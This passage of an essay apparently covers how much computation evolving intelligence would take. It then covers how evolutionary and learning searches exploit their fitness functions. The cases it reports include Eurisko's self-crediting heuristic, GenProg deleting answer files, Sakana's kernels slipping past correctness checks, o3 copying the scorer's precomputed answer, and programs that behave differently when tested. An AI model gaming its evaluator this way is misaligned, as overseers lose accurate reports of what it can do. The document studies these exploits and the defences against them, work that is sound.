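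2. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 100,000, that would make 10^24 neurons. This is on the high side, since most insects are smaller. Adding a factor of ten for all other animals gives 10^25.
3. Simulating a neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model and 1.2 million with an electrically realistic one. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, and the most abstract might need only 1.
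4. Run all this for a billion years, or about 3 × 10^16 seconds.

They estimated that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to finish in one year. Their factors give 10^34 at the low end, so the published range seems to start a thousand times too low.

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI is "transformative AI", software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts, Cotra combined steady trends in computing with several guesses at how much computation such software would need. The largest guess was the amount of computation done by evolution, which she gave a weight of 10 per cent.

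She assumed that the typical ancestor was a nematode, a tiny worm performing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 of them were alive at a time. She chose worms because they are so numerous. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, do about as much computing as all the nematodes, but humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom, low | Shulman and Bostrom, high |
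|---|---|---|---|
| Alive at one time | 10^21 animals | 10^25 neurons | 10^25 neurons |
| FLOP per second for each | 10^4 | 1 | 10^10 |
| Seconds | 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 10^41 | 3 × 10^41 | 3 × 10^51 |
| Number of 2026 training runs | 8 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^24 |

Cotra's total and the low estimate are close partly by coincidence. She counted fewer neurons, since a nematode has only about 300, but allowed more computation for each. Nearly all the difference between the low and high estimates comes from their assumptions about how much detail a simulated neuron needs, which nobody knows.

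The last row uses 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a training run. This figure is an estimate from a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, for the largest model of 2026, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, still lists the training run of Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Using that figure would make the numbers in the row about two and a half times as large.

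Cotra's total is about 77 trillion times the computation used in the largest training run of 2026. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at full speed, it would take about 4.5 trillion years to perform that much computation, more than 300 times the age of the universe.

Shulman and Bostrom judged in 2012 that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. Computing has grown faster than they assumed, because companies have also spent far more on it. The 2026 run used about 4,000 times as much computation as the fastest supercomputer of 2012 could do in a year, while hardware progress at the rate they assumed would have given a factor of about 120. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a single run would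 reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years. It almost certainly can't continue that long, because at the efficiency of today's largest data centre, 10^41 FLOP would take as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 40,000 years.

### Simulating a world as well

Both estimates cover only brains. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation also has to compute the world that supplies them. A program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Natural evolution needed no simulated environment because it took place in the physical world. Sempere did not know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and suggested a range from the game Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

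Simulating a single shared world of this kind adds almost nothing to the total computation. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of the criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the necessary hardware for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP for Minecraft and about 4 × 10^29 for one atmospheric model. Cotra's total is at least hundreds of billions of times larger than either.

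But a shared world at that level of detail would have nothing in it for 10^21 animals to see, eat or run from. If every nematode needed its own copy of Minecraft, simulating the worlds would take fifty million times as much computation as simulating the brains. In a forum discussion of *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, one reader replied that the worms hardly matter, and that a graphics card for each human-sized creature would be enough. Ten billion cards at 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second would increase Cotra's total by only half. The extra computation therefore depends on which animals need a detailed world, and a lot of the selection that produced nervous systems happened in small animals.

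The most pessimistic estimate in Ahuja and Schmidt's review comes from a blogger called Meandering Moose, who assumed that a faithful simulation has to track molecules. The estimate starts with ten billion people of 10^28 atoms each and multiplies by a million to account for all other life and its surroundings. At one operation per atom per second for a billion years, that comes to 10^60 FLOP. This is probably still too low, because one operation per second cannot capture how an atom interacts with others.

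Shulman and Bostrom thought such pessimism was unwarranted. They saw no reason why the best environment for evolving intelligence should resemble nature, and expected an artificial one designed to reward abstract reasoning to need less computation and work better. Letting robots evolve in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but the robots would have to evolve in real time, and important steps might take millions of years.

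Ege Erdil tried to avoid the problem by counting energy. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and Landauer's limit is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit of information. Erdil calculated how many bits the Earth's energy could erase, then reduced the number to account for the Earth's actual temperature, the inefficiency of real organisms, the many erasures in each FLOP and the energy that life never used. His estimate was 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the physical limit with the efficiency of the human body or brain. In their summary, they gave upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40, slightly below Cotra's estimate.

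These bounds are less firm than they look. If computation were as energy-efficient as the brain, using Cotra's estimate of the brain's computation and a power draw of about 20 watts, a billion years of sunlight could power 2 × 10^47 FLOP. A bound below 10^41 follows only if less than a millionth of the sunlight powered anything like computation. Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget does not limit what a simulation of the Earth would require.

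### What our own existence shows

All these figures assume that one run is enough, but perhaps evolution usually fails to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. The inhabitants of such a planet would still look back on a history in which evolution succeeded, just as they would if intelligence evolved easily. This is an *observation selection effect*, which arises because nobody is around to observe the failures. Our existence may therefore be very weak evidence that a rerun would work.

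How weak depends on an unsettled question about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom introduce with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. Heads and tails start out equally likely. With heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and with tails only one person in a hundred is, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The *Self-Indication Assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for possibilities with more people in them. Tails then starts out a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning your room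 number makes the chances even.

If you accept the Self-Indication Assumption, the objection disappears. There would be 10^1000 times as many observers like us if intelligence evolves easily than if it is hard to evolve, so the assumption multiplies the odds that it is easy by 10^1000. No fossil or experiment could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom accept that many people will find this objectionable, since it settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence.

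Under the Self-Sampling Assumption alone, our existence is no evidence of whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, so the evidence has to come from facts that observers wouldn't be bound to find. One is intelligence outside our own line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved memory and tool use independently, as did crows and elephants. Evolving clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems therefore can't depend on extraordinary luck, unless the luck came earlier and all these lineages share it. Such luck may have been needed to evolve nervous systems like ours, and it may also have been needed to get from clever animals to humans, which only one lineage has done.

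Timing provides more evidence. Suppose intelligence requires *n* "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t^n*. Among the rare planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the share that have already succeeded by time *t* is

(*t*/*T*)^*n*.

Humans appeared when roughly 80 per cent of the Earth's habitable period had passed, with about a billion years left. If evolving intelligence takes three hard steps, 51 per cent of the planets where it evolves would reach it that early. With seven steps, 21 per cent would, a figure the economist Robin Hanson also reached, and with a hundred, about one in five billion would. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and very likely at most one in the six million years since our ancestors separated from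 those of chimpanzees.

This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. Hanson compares the situation to people who have one hour to pick five locks, where we hear only from those who succeed. A lock that normally takes a million years looks the same in their reports as one that takes ten hours, because anyone who opened either did so within the hour. Seven steps with odds of one in a thousand each would still leave a planet with one chance in 10^21. For someone building AI, the timing of the steps matters most, because a programmer might have to repeat any luck involved in the design of neurons but not in the origin of life.

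Erdil combined these considerations with Hanson's model of how civilisations spread, and concluded that correcting for luck might raise the estimate by up to a factor of a million, to 10^47 FLOP. He argued that no correction is needed if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, because in the model, hard steps are hundreds of millions of years apart. Both conclusions depend heavily on that model.

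### What a directed search could skip

The estimates also include much computation that evolution wasted. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence and often worked against it, since large brains use energy and mature slowly, and an animal in a deadly environment may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of the selection went into other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Engineers could avoid this waste and could arrange tests of steadily increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and saw no good way to tell which. They doubted that the reduction would be enough, because under their highest estimate as many as 30 orders of magnitude would be needed.

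Cotra's total is about fourteen orders of magnitude larger than a 2026 training run, but rough arithmetic shows how the gap might shrink. If somebody already had a simulated ape and only wanted to repeat the last six million years of evolution with a population of 100,000, they would need about 2 × 10^34 FLOP, or 15 million training runs, at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain. Giving each candidate a one-hour test instead of a thirty-year life would reduce the total to about 55 training runs, which is within reach.

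Assuming a simulated ape as the starting point and an hour-long fitness test leaves out most of the problem. Nobody has a simulated ape, and most of evolution's work went into producing apes. An hour is also too short if selection is for the ability to learn, since a human infant shows little of its eventual intelligence in that time. Shulman and Bostrom themselves say that a fitness test would plausibly have to include brain development and learning, although they expect this to take far less computation than simulating a whole life.

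Jennifer Lin, another of the critics in Ahuja and Schmidt's review, argued that evolution explored a much larger space of brain designs than any researchers know how to specify. Brains change their wiring during life, for example, and have more complicated rules for how activity spreads. Searching a smaller space would take less computation, but the space might not contain a general intelligence. The shared bit for the drone's arms had the same drawback. Reducing computation by many orders of magnitude mostly depends on knowing what can safely be left out, and brute evolution was supposed to work without that knowledge.

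The practical record was discouraging too. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked why nobody had evolved nontrivial software from scratch without human intervention. He considered several explanations and concluded that the obstacle was the problem's computational complexity, at least for the methods people were using. His observation still holds as he worded it, but developers have since stopped trying to do without human knowledge. AlphaEvolve, for example, is not a counterexample because it starts from a person's code and relies on a model trained on human writing.

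### Building without understanding

The debate over these numbers reflects a disagreement about whether anyone should hope to build a mind they don't understand. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled a man who recommended neural networks to him because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it can't be what makes a network work. He suspected people liked neural networks and simulated evolution because these seemed to offer a way around their own confusion about intelligence.

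Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the history of the field in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had built their knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but general methods that used more computation eventually did better. Sutton wrote that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation grows. He wanted researchers to stop building their discoveries about how minds work into AI systems, and instead build systems that can make such discoveries themselves.

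Jeff Clune, then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, turned a similar view into a research programme the same year. He proposed an *AI-generating algorithm* that would find the components of intelligence automatically. On what he called the manual path, researchers instead discover the components one by one and later try to fit them together. The algorithm needs to search over network structures and learning rules, and to keep generating new environments for the networks to learn in. Clune took evolution on Earth as proof that such an algorithm can work, but expected that researchers would have to make theirs far more efficient.

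Developers designed the networks behind today's general models largely by hand and trained them by gradient descent, mostly on human-written text, rather than following any of these plans. Gradient descent is far more efficient than blind variation, but the text matters at least as much. It records what billions of evolved brains learned over thousands of years, so a model trained on it doesn't have to repeat the process that produced those brains. Training on text therefore skipped some of the fourteen orders of magnitude, though it's hard to say how many.

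This supports only one half of the evolutionary argument. As the argument from problem difficulty predicts, engineers were able to build general systems by a method not found in nature, and they did so much sooner than Chalmers expected. Observation selection doesn't undermine this evidence much, since we would also have been here to see the engineers fail. But their success is little evidence about whether a search starting from nothing would succeed, because these systems started from the products of human intelligence.

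Yudkowsky was wrong about what people could build without understanding how it works. Neural networks became the basis of general AI even though their builders cannot explain most of how a trained network works inside. His narrower point still holds, because the builders understood a good deal about training and used that knowledge constantly, and their ignorance of the rest never helped them. In 2021 he also attacked Cotra's method, arguing that extrapolating from current algorithms is pointless because new ideas such as the transformer change how much computation a task needs. Ahuja and Schmidt report a reply from Carl Shulman, who thinks that researchers find good algorithms fairly soon after the hardware to run them becomes available, a view that is also consistent with the transformer. If he is right, a forecaster can track computation and assume the ideas will follow.

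Sutton's essay looks like the best forecast of the three, because very general training methods kept improving with more computation. It is less clear whether language models follow his advice. In a 2025 interview, Sutton doubted that they do, because they learn by imitating people instead of from their own experience. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Clune's three searches all exist in some form, but people still do most of the work in each. Evolved and learned training rules have beaten hand-designed ones in some cases, and automated searches have found improved attention layers. In place of generated environments, developers had a huge stock of human text, which Clune had not relied on. He has since worked on systems in which a language model proposes changes to an agent's own code and the better versions survive. These systems are AI-generating algorithms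 of a kind, but they start with a model already trained on human knowledge.

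## Fitness functions and the exploits they invite

An evolutionary search depends on its fitness function, which scores each design. An engineer who wants a drone to fly well might score designs by how far they fly in a simulator. The search keeps the designs with the highest scores, including any that exploit a mistake in the simulator. It can't distinguish these from designs that would fly well in reality because it compares only the scores.

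### More candidates, more exploits

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. If the candidates are independent, a run of 1,000 has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, so an engineer who tests the evaluator on a short run will almost certainly see no exploit. The chance rises to 63 per cent for 100,000 candidates and 99.995 per cent for a million. A search as large as FunSearch's two million programs would contain about twenty exploits.

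An exploit found by a single candidate can spread through the population, because selection multiplies it. Suppose one candidate in a population of 100 uses an exploit to score ten times as much as each of the others. Under Mitchell's roulette-wheel rule, without mutation or crossover, the exploit's share of the population grows on average from 1 per cent to about 9, 50, 91 and 99 per cent over four generations.

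Exploits can also be much easier to find than solutions. If one candidate in 100,000 exploits the flaw and one in ten million solves the problem, the exploit turns up first about 99 times out of 100. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report from long experience that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving what the experimenter wanted. An exploit's score may also be unlimited, whereas the problem itself limits how well a real solution can score.

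### Eurisko's best heuristic

Douglas Lenat of Stanford University ran into this with Eurisko, a program that created, tested and kept heuristics, or rules of thumb. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that each concept and heuristic had a "Worth" of up to 1,000, which rose or fell with its record of usefulness. Heuristics could modify other heuristics, including the ones for finding new heuristics.

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how it worked through some 10,000 simulated battles. Most human players built about twenty agile ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules,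 but Eurisko won again in 1982, and they told Lenat they would end the tournaments if it won a third time. Lenat claimed 60 per cent of the credit for himself, since he had weeded out the program's mistakes along the way.

The organisers presumably wanted an entertaining contest, but their rules rewarded something else. Lenat benefited from this because he won, but he had more trouble with a heuristic called H59. It quickly reached a Worth of 999, and he and his colleagues watched it closely to find out what made it so good. All it did was add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture.

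Lenat found this kind of exploit hard to prevent. Eurisko's heuristics had full access to its code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Designers of evolutionary systems still use this remedy.

### Jumping creatures and repaired programs

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs and simulated organisms. The anecdotes show how varied exploits are and how a repair can fail. A "greatest hits" collection can't show how often exploits occur, but Lehman and colleagues believe the most common surprise in the field is a mismatch between what experimenters meant to select and what they actually selected.

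The researcher Krcah bred simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but sometimes a tall tower that scored well by standing still. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some of the new creatures scored nearly ten times as high. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air without a jump.

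GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by genetic programming, scored each candidate by how many tests it passed. When researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the test code, with nothing left to compare, gave every candidate a perfect score.

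### The AI CUDA Engineer

Language models have made such exploits more sophisticated. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves kernels, the small routines that do calculations on a GPU. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.) It translated operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into kernels, looked for faster versions, and combined the best ones. Sakana claimed that some of the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's own.

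Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that some of these kernels were bogus, and that a Twitter user who examined them helped expose this. Sakana then said in a statement, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

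That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Sakana published a more careful study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard benchmark. On average, its kernels were 3.13 times as fast as the baseline. After the researchers removed the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times, so about three-quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Some individual kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times. In some of the flawed tasks, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could swamp them. In others, the outputs hardly changed with the input, so a kernel could skip most of the work.

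The original archive of about 30,000 kernels is still useful, but only with filtering, because exploits collect among the fastest kernels when speed is the score. For a comparison with its own results, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 tasks and checked whether it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch. If it did either, the paper moved on to the next fastest.

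### The same problem outside evolution

Reward hacking also occurs outside evolution. In *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) present 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, many of them about reinforcement learning and language models. They conclude that surprising solutions, both useful and harmful, are a general feature of complex learning systems, and that large pretrained models can make the old failures worse. The anecdotes are again a selection of striking cases, but they cover enough different methods to rule out evolution as the sole cause.

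METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a close parallel to Sakana's case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), although this one involved no population or selection among candidates. OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast kernel, and a scoring program would compare the kernel's output with a known correct answer. The code o3 wrote searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that.

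A language model can work out such an exploit rather than finding it by accident, as blind mutation does. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) describes many cases from this year that look deliberate, and cites several reports that exploits have grown more complex. Using such a model to generate candidates in an evolutionary loop therefore raises the share that are exploits, and selection then spreads them. The claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking concerns random changes to a network's weights, so it is no reason to expect less reward hacking here.

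### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest account of what it takes to write a good evaluator. Over three months, eleven mathematicians from universities in the United States and Europe ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments on problems they chose in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Some were skilled programmers and others rarely wrote code. The researchers interviewed the mathematicians and analysed their messages and experiment records.

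Each experiment needed a description of the problem in ordinary language, a simple starting program, and an evaluation function that AlphaEvolve could not modify. An AI assistant drafted all three from the mathematician's description. Earlier trials inside Google had shown that both the descriptions and the drafts were sometimes wrong at first, so the mathematicians could test a set-up with little computation before launching a full search, which can take thousands of model calls over several days. At this stage, a "critique agent", a language model with a list of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had seen, checked the set-up for similar weaknesses.

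The study gives no count of exploits, but calls them a frequent failure. The critique agent caught common patterns before the search began, and participants found it helpful, but exploits still commonly appeared during searches. In one case, AlphaEvolve wrote a new type of list with a different meaning of "length", so the evaluation function measured the wrong thing. One mathematician said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". The researchers say there is little evidence of how well tools like the critique agent work.

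The mathematicians made progress by rewriting the scoring function. A typical participant ran several short experiments, inspected the results, closed the loopholes, and only then started runs of several days. Participants seldom read the evolved programs, which could be over a thousand lines long. Instead, they looked at the constructions the programs produced and at pictures of them, often knowing roughly what a plausible answer would be.

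Making a score more informative can also make it a less accurate measure of the goal. One participant's search stalled because the score gave no credit for partial progress. A member of the AlphaEvolve team suggested rewarding constructions that covered nearly all the required points. The participant also wanted partial credit, but warned that on this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They discussed a large penalty for each missing piece, which would let the search move through incomplete constructions while still favouring complete ones. Choosing the penalty's size requires some understanding of how near misses relate to real solutions.

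Mathematical knowledge also matters in the checking. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports exploits of evaluators that tested a condition only at selected points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The function −sin²(π*x*) passes because it is zero at every whole number, but it is negative everywhere else. A mathematician knows that the check must also cover the values in between. Georgiev, Tao and their colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when its user was an expert on the problem, though they attributed this mainly to the advice experts gave in the prompt.

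In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), Gergely Bérczi, one of the participants, writes that the mathematician must still design scores that reflect the intended mathematics, interpret the constructions, and prove general results from them.

The study shows that experts needed many attempts even on their own problems, but it had no comparison group of non-experts, so it can't show how much expertise helped. Much of what experts know is implicit until a search violates it. In one of Lehman's anecdotes, physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary search used it to look for low-energy arrangements. The search placed all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected the model, the next result broke a different law of physics, and they ended the collaboration.

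### Evaluators the search cannot modify

Protecting code, as Lenat did, prevents the most direct kind of exploit, in which a candidate changes its own score, but only if the system enforces the protection. OpenEvolve lets a user mark which part of a program may change, but *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve did not enforce the marks when a language model submitted edits. The standard prompt didn't mention the marks either. The researchers had to discard the result from iteration 1,264 of their search because it exploited a change to code that was supposed to be locked. They reported a program from iteration 1,073 instead.

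The same project had an exploit that protection would not have stopped. The goal was to evolve a rule for choosing which parts of a language model's working memory to keep when space is limited. In two of four early runs, the evolved program left out the step that cut its list to the permitted size, so it kept everything and scored 95.6, the same as a model with no memory limit. The evaluator did not check the length of the list, and adding a one-line check fixed the problem.

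A candidate can also gain from information it can read, as o3's kernel did. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models improve the software around an agent, has separate controls for reading and writing. The model making the improvements can see the expected answers and scores for its practice tasks, because it needs them to diagnose failures. It can write only to its own workspace, and the scoring code runs outside that workspace. Other controls are meant to stop it from passing protected answers to the agent under test. Some tasks require web access, so the benchmark also needs a safeguard against looking up the answers online, and *Evo-Bench* lists evasion of that safeguard as a separate problem.

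This kind of isolation takes few resources compared with a long search, so there is little reason to omit it. But it protects only the evaluator's code. AlphaEvolve could not change its evaluation function during the mathematicians' study, yet the redefined list still got a high score.

### Tests outside the search

Another remedy is to test the results on hidden tasks that the search did not use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses such tests to measure reward hacking across three frontier models and thousands of runs. If an agent's visible score rises but its score on the hidden tasks does not, the agent has raised the visible score without getting better at the kind of task it was meant to measure.

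Lange and colleagues used the same idea on kernels that had passed their stricter checks. They had optimised each kernel for one input size and now timed it on others. The speed advantage shrank on the new sizes for two simple operations but persisted for a more complex part of an image classifier. The two kernels whose advantage shrank gave correct results, so testing only for correctness would not have revealed the problem.

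Hidden tests lose their value if their results help decide which candidates survive. Suppose 50 finalists are all exploits, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing the hidden test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 92 per cent. An engineer who sees the failures, adjusts the search and tests again also gives exploits more chances to pass.

In another example from Lehman's collection, Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed constant for a while, then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

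Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the normal environment. Programs evolved that performed the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, at random. A program that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could still copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the normal environment and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors. The programs had evaded the earlier tests without any awareness of them, because Ofria's filter removed every fast copier except those that were slow during the test.

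### A second agent as inspector

A language model can also read each candidate and judge whether it solves the problem. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, an evolutionary system in which coding agents write the changes. After a candidate gets its score, a second agent inspects the code, and any candidate it flags as an exploit cannot become a parent.

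Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. Each condition had two runs with the same token budget. In some conditions, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. The inspector was always the weaker of the two models, GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

| Model writing the programs | Database | Flagged as exploits | Best score with inspector | Best score without |
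|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

The stronger model produced far more exploits. At a rate of 7.8 per cent, a run of 50 candidates has about a 98 per cent chance of containing at least one exploit, so modern systems are not protected by needing fewer candidates. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the view that more capable models are better at finding flaws in an evaluator.

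The evidence that the inspector helped is weaker. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved results for the stronger model, but their figures show one tie and one slightly lower score. With the weaker model, scores were lower in both cases. Inspection also uses tokens, which leaves fewer for the search. Using the stronger model and no database, Vesper produced 338 programs with the inspector and 452 without it.

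Without the inspector, the stronger model's programs reached raw scores above 10^10. The researchers later discarded every score above 3. This rule cannot reject a valid solution, because the circles' total area cannot exceed that of the square, which limits the sum of the radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. The rule removed the impossible scores with almost no computation, but it would miss a subtler exploit, such as circles that overlap slightly and score 2.7, and for many problems nobody knows a limit.

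The runs without an inspector still found good honest solutions, which is surprising because candidates with enormous scores should have taken over. This may be because Vesper keeps five separate islands and draws 30 per cent of parents from outside the top fifth by score, so honest programs could keep improving alongside the exploits.

Some developers inspect code before it runs. *Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports that a model being trained by reinforcement learning to do machine-learning engineering would shuffle the sample answer file and submit it. The developers had another model, o3-mini, read each program first, and any program it flagged got a score of −0.5 without being run. Inspecting code first is also useful in evolutionary search, because code like GenProg's file-deleting candidate can damage the evaluator as soon as it runs.

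Ishibashi and colleagues did not measure how many exploits their inspector missed, but Lange and colleagues found that language-model checkers for ordinary kernel errors were right 73 to 82 per cent of the time. Suppose an inspector correctly classifies 80 per cent of exploits and 80 per cent of legitimate candidates, and 100 of 10,000 candidates are exploits. It rejects 80 exploits and 1,980 legitimate candidates. Losing the legitimate candidates matters little in a large search, but the 20 remaining exploits may well have the highest scores in the population.

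Once an inspector decides which candidates can become parents, it is part of the fitness function, and selection favours whatever gets past it, as happened with Ofria's test. The same applies when the inspector enforces a safety constraint. Checking a random sample of survivors by hand, and keeping the results out of the search, would at least show how many exploits are getting through.

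## Whether people can understand what evolution produces

Inspecting the candidates that survive a search helps only if the inspector can understand them. Understanding can mean knowing how the search encodes, changes and scores candidates. It can also mean knowing how the finished product works, well enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. Or it can mean knowing why the search selected that product, which requires knowing which of its features raised its score.

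People can understand how a genetic algorithm works, what an evolved program does, or why it scored well without understanding the other two. Mitchell's genetic algorithm has six steps, but someone who knows them still knows nothing about the design that a particular run will produce. A programmer can also follow every line of an evolved program and be wrong about which lines produced its score.

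### Thompson's circuit

The classic example of an evolved design that is hard to understand is an electronic circuit that a genetic algorithm designed at the University of Sussex. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes how every candidate was tested on a real chip instead of in a simulation, so that the search could use anything the silicon could do.

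The chip was a field-programmable gate array, which a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. It had 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of them. Each cell computed a simple logical function and exchanged signals with its four neighbours. Eighteen bits set up each cell, so each candidate circuit was a string of 1,800 bits.

The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought it couldn't be done that way. A cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

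He started with 50 random strings. In each generation, he kept the best string and bred 49 more, using crossover and an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To score a string, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played the two tones in ten half-second bursts in random order, and measured how much the average output voltage differed between them. An earlier scoring method had failed because it checked only whether the output counted as a logical 0 or 1, so small improvements did not raise the score.

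The best circuit in the starting population put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 3,500, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope except for rare spikes, which disappeared around generation 4,100. The run went on to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells the circuit needed. A program picked cells at random, fixed each one's output at 0 or 1, and undid the change if the score fell. Only 32 cells were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing one of them disrupted the circuit badly, although its output was not connected to anything. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

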